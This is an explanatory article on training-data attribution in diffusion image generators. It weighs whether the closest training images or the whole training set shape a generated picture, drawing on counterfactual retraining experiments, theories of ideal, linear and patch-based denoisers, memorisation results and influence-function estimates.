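# Do the most similar training images or the whole training set shape a generated image?

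## The question and the experiment that would answer it

An image generator is a program trained on existing pictures to make new ones, usually from a short written description called a prompt. Research models train on a few hundred to a few hundred thousand images, and commercial models on as many as billions. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps until a picture remains. The result rarely matches any single training picture, but the generator could not have made it without training on them.

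That leaves open where a particular generated picture came from. Suppose a model produces a lighthouse at dusk. The few training photographs that look most like it may have shaped it most, or the many other photographs, of harbours, streetlamps and evening skies, may have shaped it just as much. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) places this question at the centre of lawsuits, licensing deals and proposed regulations. If a few similar photographs shaped the picture, their makers have an obvious claim to credit, but if the whole collection did, it is much harder to say whom to pay.

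### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Training a diffusion model means fitting a neural network to one task, telling noise from picture. In the standard recipe, as Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, describe it, the training program takes an image from the collection, picks one of (typically) 1,000 noise levels at random, and mixes in noise of that strength:

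noisy image = a × clean image + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

As the noise level rises, a falls from close to 1, where the picture is only grainy, to close to 0, where nothing recognisable is left. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The program squares the difference between that estimate and the noise it added, then slightly adjusts the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error, and moves on to another image. Subtracting the estimated noise from the noisy image gives an estimate of the clean one, which is why the trained network is called a denoiser.

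Because this procedure does not store the training images, each one affects the model only through the small changes it makes to the weights, and every other image changes those same weights.

To generate an image, the program draws random noise and passes it to the denoiser along with the prompt. The denoiser estimates the picture behind the noise, the program moves a small step towards that estimate, and the cycle repeats with less noise each time. The early estimates are vague. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) found that a face model's estimates all resemble much the same average face for roughly the first fifth of the steps, whatever face emerges later. Particular features then settle quite suddenly. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) restarted the generation of one horse picture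 many times from intermediate points. The share of restarts that ended in a horse rose sharply between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000 to 0.

An image's seed is the random noise it is generated from. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) names the prompt and the seed as the main sources of variation in what a trained text-to-image model produces. The same model, prompt and seed produce the same picture each time, so researchers can change only the model and see what happens to the picture.

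### Similarity and influence

Researchers can measure how similar two images are without knowing how either was made. The simplest measure is the distance between their pixel values. A shifted copy of an image can score badly on this measure, so researchers also compare images in a feature space, using the numerical descriptions that a vision network produces. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, tends to place two images close together when they show the same sort of thing. DINO, which is trained on images without captions, provides another feature space. These measures can disagree, so "the closest images" always means the closest under a stated measure.

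Influence is a relation between a picture and the training that led to it. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues define it by what would have happened otherwise: a set of training images is influential for an output if a model retrained from scratch without that set can no longer reproduce the output. Researchers call such a model a counterfactual model, and the procedure leave-K-out retraining, K being the number of images removed. The size of the influence is then a distance:

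influence of a set = distance between the picture from the full model and the picture from the model without that set, given the same seed and prompt

They also measure how much worse the retrained model is at denoising the original image. This can detect cases the distance misses, where the model could still generate the image but no longer does so from the original seed.

A training image can resemble a generated image without having influenced it, and the reverse is also possible. A generated portrait may resemble a training portrait only because both are ordinary portraits in soft light, while the denoiser may have learned how shadows fall from photographs of quite different subjects. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) gives an example of resemblance with little influence. A model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose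 closest training image by pixel distance was *View of Castel Gandolfo*, by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. When Dai and Gifford regenerated the picture without the influence of any of Jones's work, it hardly changed. The same test on a model trained on only 1,336 artworks gave a markedly different picture. A similarity score cannot show whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence, but James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that attribution would, if it worked.

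### Two rival answers

People have often assumed that the training images most similar to a generated image are the ones that shaped it. In February 2023 the company Chroma launched Stable Attribution, a website for tracing the pictures made by Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. According to Chroma's *Anton Teaches Packy AI Ep. 6* (2023), the site identified the training images that "most contributed" to a given picture. FlowingData described it at the time as looking for the most similar images. The site's own explanation, quoted in a forum post on *Stable Attribution*, simply asserted that, because of how training works, "the most influential images are the most visually similar ones". Skeptics soon suggested that the site was finding look-alikes rather than sources. It has since closed.

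*EKILA* (Balan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to pay royalties. The system cuts a generated picture into 21 patches (the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths), searches the training set for similar patches, and has a second network check each candidate match. It then divides royalties among the owners of the matching images in proportion to their scores. The case for paying only these owners is largely practical, since it isn't feasible to pay every contributor to a model trained on millions of images. Balan and colleagues tested accuracy by asking crowd workers whether each generated picture and its match looked alike. This measures how well the system finds look-alikes, and the system would score just as well if look-alikes had no influence on the generated picture. The paper's conclusion acknowledges that it assumes correlation is a good approximation to causation,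 because retraining is impractical at the scale of commercial datasets. Some of the same researchers later worked on *ProMark* (2024), which puts watermarks into training images so that attribution can follow a causal trace.

The assumption has some basis. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, report general agreement among researchers that training images do not contribute equally to a given output. When a model has memorised an image closely enough to reproduce it, the matching training image is clearly the source. The dispute is about outputs that don't reproduce a memorised image. For these, the researchers warn that "assessing visual similarity is not equivalent to attributing data influence". They also point out that CLIP learned its descriptions for a different task.

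The opposing view is that the whole training set shapes the picture, because every training image helped to set the weights and the generator uses only the weights to make a picture. In conventional training, as Dai and Gifford put it, "every model parameter becomes causally entangled with every training sample". This is true, but it holds equally for every picture the model will ever make, so it cannot explain why this seed and prompt gave a lighthouse with a red door. An image can also have moved every weight a little without visibly changing this picture. Both sides need to know how much the picture would change if the model had been trained without the images in question.

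### Four more models

Suppose that cost were no object. Train a model on the full collection, choose a seed and a prompt, and keep the resulting picture as the target. Choose K, say 100, and find the K training images closest to the target. Then train four more models from scratch by the same recipe, each on a different training set:

- (a) the full set without the K closest images
- (b) the full set without K images picked at random
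- (c) the K closest images and nothing else
- (d) entirely different images of the same kind, such as other people's faces if the originals were faces

Give each model the original seed and prompt, and compare its picture with the target.

Removing the training images most similar to the target tests whether the model needed them to generate it. If the target changes a great deal, they supplied something that the remaining images could not. If it barely changes, the model did not need them, however closely they resemble it. Removing 100 images at random provides a comparison, because losing any 100 images may change the picture somewhat, particularly when the training set is small. If removing the 100 most similar images changes the target no more than removing a random 100, their resemblance gave them no special role.

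Training a model on only the images closest to the target tests whether they were sufficient to produce it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training images in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* and found that a model with far more capacity than its data can fill returns only replicas of its training images. A model trained on 100 pictures of lighthouses will therefore probably return one of those pictures, which will resemble the target because the experimenter chose it for that resemblance. The result is evidence of sufficiency only if the new picture is closer to the target than any of the 100 training images.

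Necessity and sufficiency are independent of each other, which gives four possible outcomes for the closest images:

| Target without the closest images | Target from the closest images alone | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Changes greatly | Returns | The closest images did nearly all the work |
| Changes greatly | Does not return | The model needed them, and needed other images too |
| Hardly changes | Returns | They were enough, but other images could stand in for them |
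| Hardly changes | Does not return | The target depended on something spread more widely through the set |

A large change after removing the most similar training images, as in the second row, would not show that they alone shaped the generated image, because thousands of other training images could be necessary too.

Replacing the whole training set with different images of the same kind tests whether the generated image depended on anything peculiar to the original set. If the model still produces the same picture, no particular training image was necessary, not even the most similar ones. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained models on two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 face photographs. From the same seed, the models produced visibly similar faces, closer to each other than to the nearest training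 photographs. They found that much of this similarity follows from statistics the two sets share, namely the average image and the way pixels vary together. When they divided the photographs so that these statistics differed, the similarity weakened, so the result depends on the new images being of the same kind as the originals.

Such a result would not by itself show that the whole training set shapes the image, though, because a second collection of faces contains look-alikes of its own, and those might have the same effect as the look-alikes in the first. To rule that out, one would have to remove the closest images from the second collection as well.

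Nobody can run this whole experiment at will on a commercial generator. Training a large model even once is beyond most organisations, as Wang, Efros and colleagues note, so researchers retrain small models or look for substitutes. Wang, Efros and colleagues reversed the experiment by taking a finished Stable Diffusion model, training it further on one image or a small group, and generating pictures that those images were known to have influenced. They made more than 18,000 models this way. The pictures can be used to test other methods of detecting influence, but the setting favours the added image, which gets a round of training almost to itself instead of being one among billions.

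### Why the old seed still works

All these comparisons assume that a retrained model, given the old seed, would produce the old picture if nothing relevant had changed. In principle it might not, because training involves chance, from the initial weights to the noise mixed into each image. Two networks might learn equally good but unrelated mappings from noise to pictures, so a seed that gave a lighthouse in one might give a cow in the other. Retraining would then change the picture completely even on the same images, and the experiment could not isolate the effect of changing the training set.

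Georgiev and colleagues independently trained many diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that the same seed produced nearly indistinguishable images across models. They called this property seed consistency. They also saw a looser form of it across several released versions of Stable Diffusion, although versions that share part of their training are a weaker test than models trained independently.

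Zhang and colleagues found the same agreement between diffusion models with different network designs and training procedures. They counted two pictures as a match when a copy-detection network rated their similarity above 0.6, and estimated the match rate from 10,000 seeds. Two older families of generators, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, showed no comparable agreement, so the thought experiment suits diffusion models in particular.

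What counts as the same seed depends on the sampler, the procedure that runs the denoising steps. Some samplers are deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, but others add fresh noise at every step. Emmerling and colleagues tested the second kind on face models trained on different photographs, scoring pairs of images by cosine similarity, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The average similarity was 0.91 with the same injected noise and 0.02 with different injected noise. When the injected noise was the same, sharing the starting noise as well raised similarity only from 0.89 to 0.93. Repeating the experiment with this kind of sampler therefore requires replaying the entire sequence of noise.

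Even then, the match is close but not perfect. The experiment therefore needs one more model, retrained on the full training set, to show how much the picture changes by chance. Removing images is evidence that they shaped the picture only if the picture changes by more than that.

### Images that can stand in for each other

Suppose the training set contains two photographs of one unusual lighthouse, taken a second apart, and the generated image shows its crooked green lantern room. If we remove either photograph and retrain the model, the image barely changes, because the other photograph still supplies the lantern room. If we remove both, the lantern room disappears. Each photograph has an influence of about zero when tested alone, yet together they account for the most distinctive thing in the image. This is called redundancy, which means that several training images supply the same information,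 so the model does not depend on any single one of them.

Redundancy can be spread over many more images than a pair of duplicates. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* if a developer removed the painting and everything else by Hockney from the training set. Dai called the case speculative but thought it possible, since parodies and passing glimpses of the painting might remain. Dai and Gifford conjecture that large training sets are redundant in this way, with the features that matter scattered over many images, and that this is why removing any one image so often changes nothing. This remains a conjecture because their experiments measure what happens after a removal, which does not show where the features were.

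The choice of K matters in the thought experiment because the training set is redundant. If K is too small, near-duplicates of the removed images remain, and an unchanged picture shows only that those particular images were replaceable. A large enough K is bound to change the picture, since in the limit nothing is left to train on. A single value of K therefore tells us little. It would be more informative to raise K gradually, removing either the closest images or random ones, and compare how many must be removed before the picture changes.

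The answer also depends on whether the question is about the influence of each image or the total influence of a group. The closest images may each have much more influence than an average training image, while the rest have more influence in total because there are so many of them. Both camps could then be right, one about individual images and the other about the whole set. Adding up the scores of a group's members doesn't give the group's influence either. Each of the two lighthouse photographs scores zero because removing it alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the lantern room disappear. Dai gave Yavuz the extreme case, saying that if every artist withdrew and every piece of artwork were taken out, the model would not exist.

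## What the mathematics of denoising predicts

The denoising task has an exact solution for any finite training set, so we can work out part of the thought experiment mathematically. The solution is a formula that gives every training image a weight, which is how much that image counts at each step. A generator that followed this formula would only reproduce its training images. Trained networks depart from it, so theorists have looked for other formulas that come closer to what networks produce. These formulas give quite different answers about which images matter.

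### The ideal denoiser

Training multiplies the clean image by a, which fades it, and adds noise. Dividing the noisy image by a gives x, the clean image plus noise of standard deviation σ = b/a. Generation starts with a large σ and ends with σ close to 0.

Because training penalises squared error, the best estimate when several answers are possible is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. Here the possible answers are the training images and nothing else, since the program made every noisy example from one of them. It was equally likely to pick any of them, so the probability that x came from a given training image depends only on how likely the noise was to turn that image into x. Diffusion models use Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, for which this probability falls with the squared distance between the two. The best possible estimate is therefore a weighted average of all the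 training images:

estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with each wᵢ proportional to exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here dᵢ is the pixel distance between x and training image i, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers call this rule the ideal or optimal denoiser.

In this example, the training set has three images, at squared distances of 100, 120 and 200 from x. The effective number of images is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals 3 if the three images have equal weights and 1 if a single image has all the weight.

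| Noise variance σ² | Weight at 100 | Weight at 120 | Weight at 200 | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.2 |

The images' relative weights depend only on the gaps between their squared distances, and the noise level determines how strongly. In both rows, the nearest image's squared distance is 20 less than the next nearest's. That gap makes the nearest image's weight about 1.1 times the next one's at σ² = 100, and about 12 times at σ² = 4.

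A real training set has far more distant images than near ones. Suppose one image lies at a squared distance of 100 and a thousand others lie at 200. At σ² = 100, the near image still has the largest weight, but it is less than 0.2% of the total. At σ² = 4, it is 99.6%. Under the ideal rule, then, the whole training set determines the estimate at high noise and the nearest image determines it at low noise.

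*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the resulting feedback. As the emerging picture moves towards one training image, that image's weight rises, and the ideal denoiser pulls the picture harder towards it, which raises the weight again. This continues until the picture is a copy of that image. Generating with the ideal denoiser also exactly reverses the process of adding noise, which leads to the same conclusion. Since that process started from the training images, its reversal has to end at them.

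A model that had learned this rule perfectly would copy a single training image. If that image were removed from the training set, the same seed would produce a copy of a different one. The rest of the training set would also affect the result, because the broad averages at high noise steer the picture towards one training image rather than another. Removing distant images could therefore in principle change which image is copied, but nothing from those distant images would be visible in the result.

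Trained networks closely match the ideal denoiser only at some noise levels. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared four networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the ideal denoiser, giving them all the same training images with noise added. Across noise levels from σ = 0.01 to σ = 100, the networks matched it closely at both ends of the range but differed from it between about σ = 0.3 and σ = 10. The differences were much the same across network designs.

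The match at low noise is less impressive than it sounds, because a lightly noised training image is still clearly closest to its original. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested images from outside the training set. With a little noise added, the trained network returned roughly the same image, whereas the ideal denoiser returned the closest training image. Training at low noise includes no inputs so far from every training image, so it doesn't teach the network to do what the ideal denoiser does with them.

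### A denoiser that knows only averages

At the opposite extreme is a denoiser with no access to individual images. Suppose that each output pixel can only be a weighted sum of the input pixels plus a constant. The best denoiser of this linear kind is

estimate = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ)

where μ is the average training image, I is the identity matrix, and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how each pair of pixels varies together across the training set.

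Any image differs from the average by a mixture of basic patterns, called principal components. In a set of faces, one might be overall brightness and another light from the left. A pattern's variance λ is large if the training images differ greatly in how much of it they contain. The linear denoiser measures how much of each pattern x contains, multiplies that amount by λ/(λ + σ²), and adds the results to the average image. When the noise variance σ² is 100, it keeps 90% of a pattern with variance 900 but only 1% of a pattern with variance 1. When σ² is 4, it keeps more than 99% of the strong pattern and 20% of the weak one. Early estimates therefore stay close to the average image, as Emmerling and colleagues saw in their face model, and detail appears as the noise falls.

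Two training sets with the same average and covariance give the same linear denoiser, even if they have no image in common. Removing one image from a set of n shifts the average by that image's difference from the average, divided by n − 1, and changes the covariance by a similarly small amount. An ordinary image in a large set therefore has little influence on the denoiser. Resemblance also matters little, because a training image and its opposite, in which every difference from the average is reversed, contribute identically to the covariance although they look nothing alike.

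Different samples of photographs have slightly different averages and covariances, so linear denoisers trained on them will differ a little. Wang and colleagues, who trained the pair of face models on separate photographs, treated the average as known and calculated how much the denoisers would differ because of chance variation in the covariance.

On average, they found, a limited training set acts like extra noise. The denoiser behaves as if the noise variance were not σ² but a larger number κ. Their equation for κ can be rearranged as

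κ = σ² / (1 − m/n)

where m is roughly the number of patterns strong enough to stand out from the noise (precisely, the sum of λ/(λ + κ) over all patterns). If m is half of n, the effective noise variance is double the real one, but if m is a hundredth of n, it is only about 1% higher. With too few images, the denoiser mistakes weak patterns for noise, suppresses them and pulls the picture towards the average.

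They also derived how much the estimate varies from one random sample of n images to another. Along a pattern with variance λ, the result is

variance = κ² / (n − m₂) × λ/(λ + κ)² × S

where m₂ is a count much like m, and S depends on the noisy image and grows as it departs from the average along the strongest patterns. For large n the variance falls as 1/n, so ten times as many images leave about a tenth of it. The factor λ/(λ + κ)² is largest when λ equals κ, which means that two samples disagree most about patterns roughly as strong as the current noise. For faces, those are broad shapes at high noise and fine highlights at low noise. In finished pictures the broad patterns begin to agree at quite small sample sizes, while the details need many more images. Some seeds are also more sensitive to the choice of sample than others.

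Real networks show these effects, but not in the predicted amounts. Networks that Wang and colleagues trained on 3,000 faces produced smoother, more average-looking faces, but the effect had disappeared by 30,000 training faces. Across 1,000 seeds, the formula's predictions of which pictures would vary most had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual variation, which is real but weak. The networks also varied much more than the formula predicts, so it's safer to use it for predicting where pictures will differ than by how much.

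If a generator were linear, the whole training set would shape its images, but only through statistics that would be almost the same for any other large sample of the same kind.

### Different patches from different images

The ideal denoiser only copies, and the linear one cannot copy at all. Kamb and Ganguli looked for something in between by starting from the ideal rule and adding two restrictions. Both come from convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. Each output pixel may depend only on a window of the noisy image around it (locality), and the denoiser must treat a window in the same way wherever it lies (equivariance). The best denoiser under these restrictions looks much like the ideal one, except that it works on patches:

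estimate for a pixel = weighted average of the centre pixels of all training patches, with weights proportional to exp(−(patch distance)² / 2σ²)

Every pixel now has its own set of weights. In the lighthouse picture, the sky could come from one photograph and the sea wall from another, so no single photograph would have to look like the whole picture.

Kamb and Ganguli give a minimal example with two training images, one all black and the other all white. The ideal denoiser can return only those two images. With windows three pixels square, the patch rule can return any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the window around it. A huge number of images meet this condition, including one that is black on the left and white on the right, even though neither training image contains an edge.

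The window shrinks during generation. In the networks Kamb and Ganguli measured, it was large at the start and less than about 5 pixels across near the end. They use this to explain the extra limbs familiar from generated images. Late in the process, a part of the picture that is becoming a trouser leg receives no information from parts more than a few pixels away, so nothing keeps the number of legs at two. Given the same seeds, their formula and a trained network both produced three-legged trousers.

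Under this theory, attribution is a question about patches rather than whole images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, under their rule, each pixel of the finished picture equals the centre pixel of the training patch closest to the patch around it. The closest training patches therefore shape the picture, but a search for similar whole images could easily miss them. Niedoba and colleagues, who independently developed a similar patch rule, suggest using the patch weights to identify the training images that influenced a picture. That should work best for distinctive patches. Small patches of plain sky are highly redundant, with close matches in thousands of photographs, so the rule would spread its weight thinly over all of them.

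Researchers disagree about why networks denoise each pixel mainly from the area around it. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to convolution, but Lukoianov and colleagues trace it to the training data. They compared convolutional networks with transformers, whose design lets any part of an image affect any other, and found that both relied on similar neighbourhoods around each pixel. The linear denoiser's neighbourhoods, which follow directly from the covariance of the training images, were much the same. In a network trained on centred faces, the neighbourhoods followed correlations such as the one between the two eyes, instead of forming simple squares.

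In their most convincing test, Lukoianov and colleagues added the shape of a letter W, in a random colour, to every image in CIFAR-10 and trained a convolutional network from scratch. The W then appeared in the map of which input pixels affected a given output pixel. This suggests that statistics of the whole training set determine which parts of the noisy image affect each pixel, even if particular patches from the closest images supply its content. They used this to build a rule that chooses which pixels to compare from the covariance, and then weights the training images by their closeness on those pixels.

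### How well the formulas predict real pictures

Each formula can generate pictures by itself, so researchers can give it the same seed as a trained network and compare the results. The usual score is r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than a flat average, and negative for anything worse. Kamb and Ganguli report median scores between 0.89 and 0.96 for convolutional networks on four sets of small images. Later comparisons were less favorable. The table gives the CIFAR-10 scores from Lukoianov and colleagues and from *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026). Both papers also score a second trained network, which indicates how high a formula could reasonably be expected to score.

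| Predictor | Score in the 2025 comparison by Lukoianov and colleagues | Score in the 2026 comparison by Niedoba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Patch rule of Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 2024 patch rule of Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Covariance-based rule of Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Patch rule tuned to imitate a network | not tested | 0.76 |
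| Second trained network | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The ideal denoiser scores poorly in both columns, so these networks are not simply retrieving the nearest training image. The scores are otherwise hard to interpret. Kamb and Ganguli's rule scores about 0.9 in their own tests but 0.30 in someone else's, possibly because its window sizes have to be fitted to each network.

More seriously, a high r² is weak evidence that a picture came from particular patches, because the linear denoiser, which has no access to individual images, beats all the untuned patch rules in the 2026 comparison. On animal faces it also beats the tuned one, though only by 0.68 to 0.67. r² depends heavily on broad layout and colour, which the average and covariance already predict well, whereas individual training images would be more likely to show in the details. The ranking also depends on the measure, since the 2024 patch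 rule beats the linear denoiser by mean squared error on CIFAR-10, at 0.042 against 0.055.

One experiment in the 2026 paper gives more direct evidence on whether the exact training images matter. Niedoba and colleagues enlarged the collection of images that their tuned patch rule averages over. Adding a mirror image of every training picture raised the rule's score from 0.73 to 0.74, and adding an equal number of pictures made by a diffusion model raised it to 0.76. The rule predicted the network better when it could draw on images that were never in the training set. The gain is small, though, and the diffusion model was trained on the same data, so its pictures may have carried some of its tendencies into the rule.

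### When networks begin to copy

A network trained for long enough on few enough images does approach the ideal denoiser. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) tracked this in networks trained on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

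With a network of 4 million weights, good faces appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began later for larger sets, after about 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. Between the first good faces and the start of copying, the network makes good faces that aren't copies, and this period grows longer as the set grows. For the 100 images in the thought experiment, the same rate gives 30,000 steps, so copying would start before the model could make a good picture.

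Repetition alone does not explain why networks trained on smaller sets start copying sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues used batches of up to 512 images, so a network trained on a smaller set processed each image more often in the same number of steps. By the time copying began, a network had typically processed each image about 150,000 times. But they also trained networks on the entire set at every step, so that after a given number of steps all the networks had processed each of their images the same number of times. Larger sets still delayed copying in proportion to their size.

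Their explanation is that the ideal rule is harder to learn when there are many images. At low noise the rule is extremely jagged, since a slight change in the noisy picture can switch the estimate from one training image to another. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first and jagged ones much later. The smooth function a network learns first barely depends on which images it trained on, and the network starts to fit individual images only after much longer training. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same two stages in a simplified network whose behaviour they could calculate. Wider networks reached both stages sooner. The theory predicts that copying never begins above a certain number of images, which depends on the network, because the network can't represent such a jagged function.

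The figure of 300 steps per image varies with how the network is trained. Wang and colleagues trained colour-image networks for only 50,000 steps and found that those trained on 1,000 images or fewer largely reproduced them. They used Adam, which trains faster than the plain gradient descent behind the figure of 300. Bonnaire and colleagues also saw both stages arrive much sooner with Adam, on artificial data. The dependence on the size of the training set probably does carry over. Longer training alone can the shift the same network from being shaped by general statistics to being shaped by single images.

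### What changes in a large text-to-image model

Almost all of this work concerns small pictures, usually 32 or 64 pixels across, that each show a single subject. Niedoba and colleagues warn that more complex pictures may need further theory. Many commercial-style generators also include attention layers, which let distant parts of an image affect each other, and work on a compressed code instead of on pixels. Kamb and Ganguli say their theory covers neither. When they still tested their rule on a CIFAR-10 network with attention, its median score was 0.77, against 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. The network often produced a recognisable object where the rule gave only a matching jumble of patches. For a model that works on compressed codes, all these formulas would have to use distances between codes, and two images with similar codes need not share any patch of pixels.

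The results on copying come from networks with 1 million to 16 million parameters, and they describe the typical training image. They don't show when a much larger model would memorise an image that appears hundreds of times in its training set. In the ideal rule, at least, an image that appears a hundred times gets a hundred times the weight it would get if it appeared once. Released models also reproduce some of their training images.

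A more basic problem is that the formulas don't include prompts. They can easily be extended so that the denoiser also receives a caption, and the ideal estimate is then an average over only the training images with that caption. When a caption belongs to a single image, the ideal estimate is that image at every noise level, so there is no early stage in which the whole collection counts. When a prompt matches no training caption, the ideal estimate is undefined, because the training task doesn't specify an answer for it. A model that produces a sensible picture for a new prompt is therefore relying on what its network generalized from other captions, which none of these theories describes.

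## Estimating each image's influence without retraining

Measuring every training image's influence by retraining would take one new model per image, or about 100,000 models for MS COCO, a commonly used collection of captioned photographs. Influence estimates replace the retraining with a calculation on the existing model. They use the trained network's weights instead of an ideal denoiser's formula, so they also work for models that take prompts.

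### From a training image to a score

A network's loss on an image is its squared denoising error, averaged over many noise levels and draws of noise. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An influence function uses gradients to predict how the loss on a generated image would differ if a training image had been left out.

Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) derive influence functions for image generators in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*. They gradually reduce how much a training image counts, instead of removing the image all at once.

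1. Training has found the weights with the lowest total loss over the training set. At that point the images' gradients add up to zero, since any leftover slope would let the total fall further.
2. Let one training image count for only a fraction 1 − ε of its usual amount. Its gradient, g, no longer fully offsets the others, which leaves a slope of −εg.
3. The weights shift until the slope is zero again. For a small ε, the shift is εH⁻¹g, where H is the curvature of the total loss (its Hessian matrix). The curvature records how quickly the slope changes as the weights move.
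4. Multiplying this shift by q, the gradient of the loss on the generated picture, gives the change in that loss. Extending the prediction to ε = 1, where the image is gone, gives the score.

influence score = qᵀH⁻¹g

A positive score means that the model would denoise the picture less well without the training image, so the image helped to produce it.

The training gradient g shows which weights the training image affects, and the query gradient q shows which weights matter for the generated image. If the two gradients have nothing in common, the score is usually close to zero, however alike the images look. The inverse curvature H⁻¹ adjusts for redundancy. When thousands of training images affect the same combination of weights, the curvature is high and removing one image barely changes those weights, but the effect is larger when only a few images do and the curvature is low.

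### Influence per image and in total

Suppose a model has two features, each controlled by one weight. The first is how light falls on ordinary scenes, and the second is the look of a lighthouse's lantern room. Of the 1,000 training images, 990 ordinary ones affect only the first feature, so each has the gradient (1, 0). The 10 images closest to the target affect only the second, so each has the gradient (0, 1). If each image adds 1 to the curvature of its feature, H has 990 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A training image's score is the target's dependence on that image's feature, divided by the feature's curvature.

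| Query gradient of the picture | One close image | One ordinary image | All 10 close images | All 990 ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 0.1 | 0.003 | 1 | 3 |

Which group has more influence depends on whether we compare single images or group totals. For the query (1, 1), a close image has about 100 times the influence of an ordinary one, but the two groups have equal totals. For the query (3, 1), which depends more on ordinary lighting, a close image has 33 times the influence of an ordinary one, but the ordinary images together have three times the influence of the close ones.

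In this example, a group's total depends only on how much the picture relies on the group's feature. That total is divided among the group's images, so if there were 100 lighthouse photographs instead of 10, each would score 0.01 and the total would still be 1.

The example leaves out negative scores. Images that help produce the picture have positive scores, and images that hinder it have negative ones. The gradients cancel at the minimum, so the scores over a whole training set add up to zero. The training set's total influence therefore means little unless we count only the positive scores or ignore the signs.

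### Fitting the formula to a large network

For a network with 10 million weights, H has 100 trillion entries, too many to store or invert. Researchers usually begin with the Gauss-Newton approximation, which treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. Mlodozeniec and colleagues then use a method called K-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with 2 million. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects the size of the curvature along its main directions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal of H so that the calculation never divides by a number close to zero.

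TRAK, which Georgiev and colleagues adapted to diffusion models, compresses the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, while roughly preserving how much any two gradients overlap. It then estimates the curvature by multiplying each compressed training gradient by itself and summing the results. Because the outcome of a single training run depends partly on chance, Georgiev and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 models for CIFAR-10 and 50 for MS COCO.

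D-TRAK, by Zheng and colleagues, replaces the loss in TRAK with the squared size of the network's output, as if the correct output were always zero. The derivation doesn't justify this change, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that D-TRAK's designers chose it for its benchmark results. D-TRAK nevertheless predicts the effects of retraining better than TRAK does.

One possible reason is that the loss is the wrong thing to track. If the correct value is 5 and removing a training image moves the network's prediction from 4 to 6, the squared error stays at 1 even though the prediction has changed. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) therefore defines influence by how far the model's predictions shift.

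### Unlearning the generated picture

The influence formula gives the same number if the training image and the generated image are swapped. That helps explain why Wang and colleagues, who defined influence by leave-K-out retraining, could estimate it in reverse, by making the model unlearn the generated image and then checking which training images it had also forgotten.

To unlearn the generated picture, they change the weights in the direction that raises its loss. This alone would damage everything else the model can do, so they use the Fisher information matrix, another approximation to the curvature, to limit changes that would harm other images. They also change only the parts of the network that connect the prompt to the picture. Each training image's score is how much its loss increases after the unlearning. This method needs one round of unlearning for the whole training set, whereas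 unlearning the training images would take a separate round for each.

Every training image still has to go through the altered model, so an improved version of the method takes two hours per generated picture with 100,000 training images. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training a small network to imitate the unlearning method's rankings. They generated 5,000 pictures, used unlearning to rank 10,000 candidate training images for each, and trained the network to place each picture close to its highest-ranked images in a new feature space. Attribution then takes only a similarity search, which finishes in a few seconds even for Stable Diffusion.

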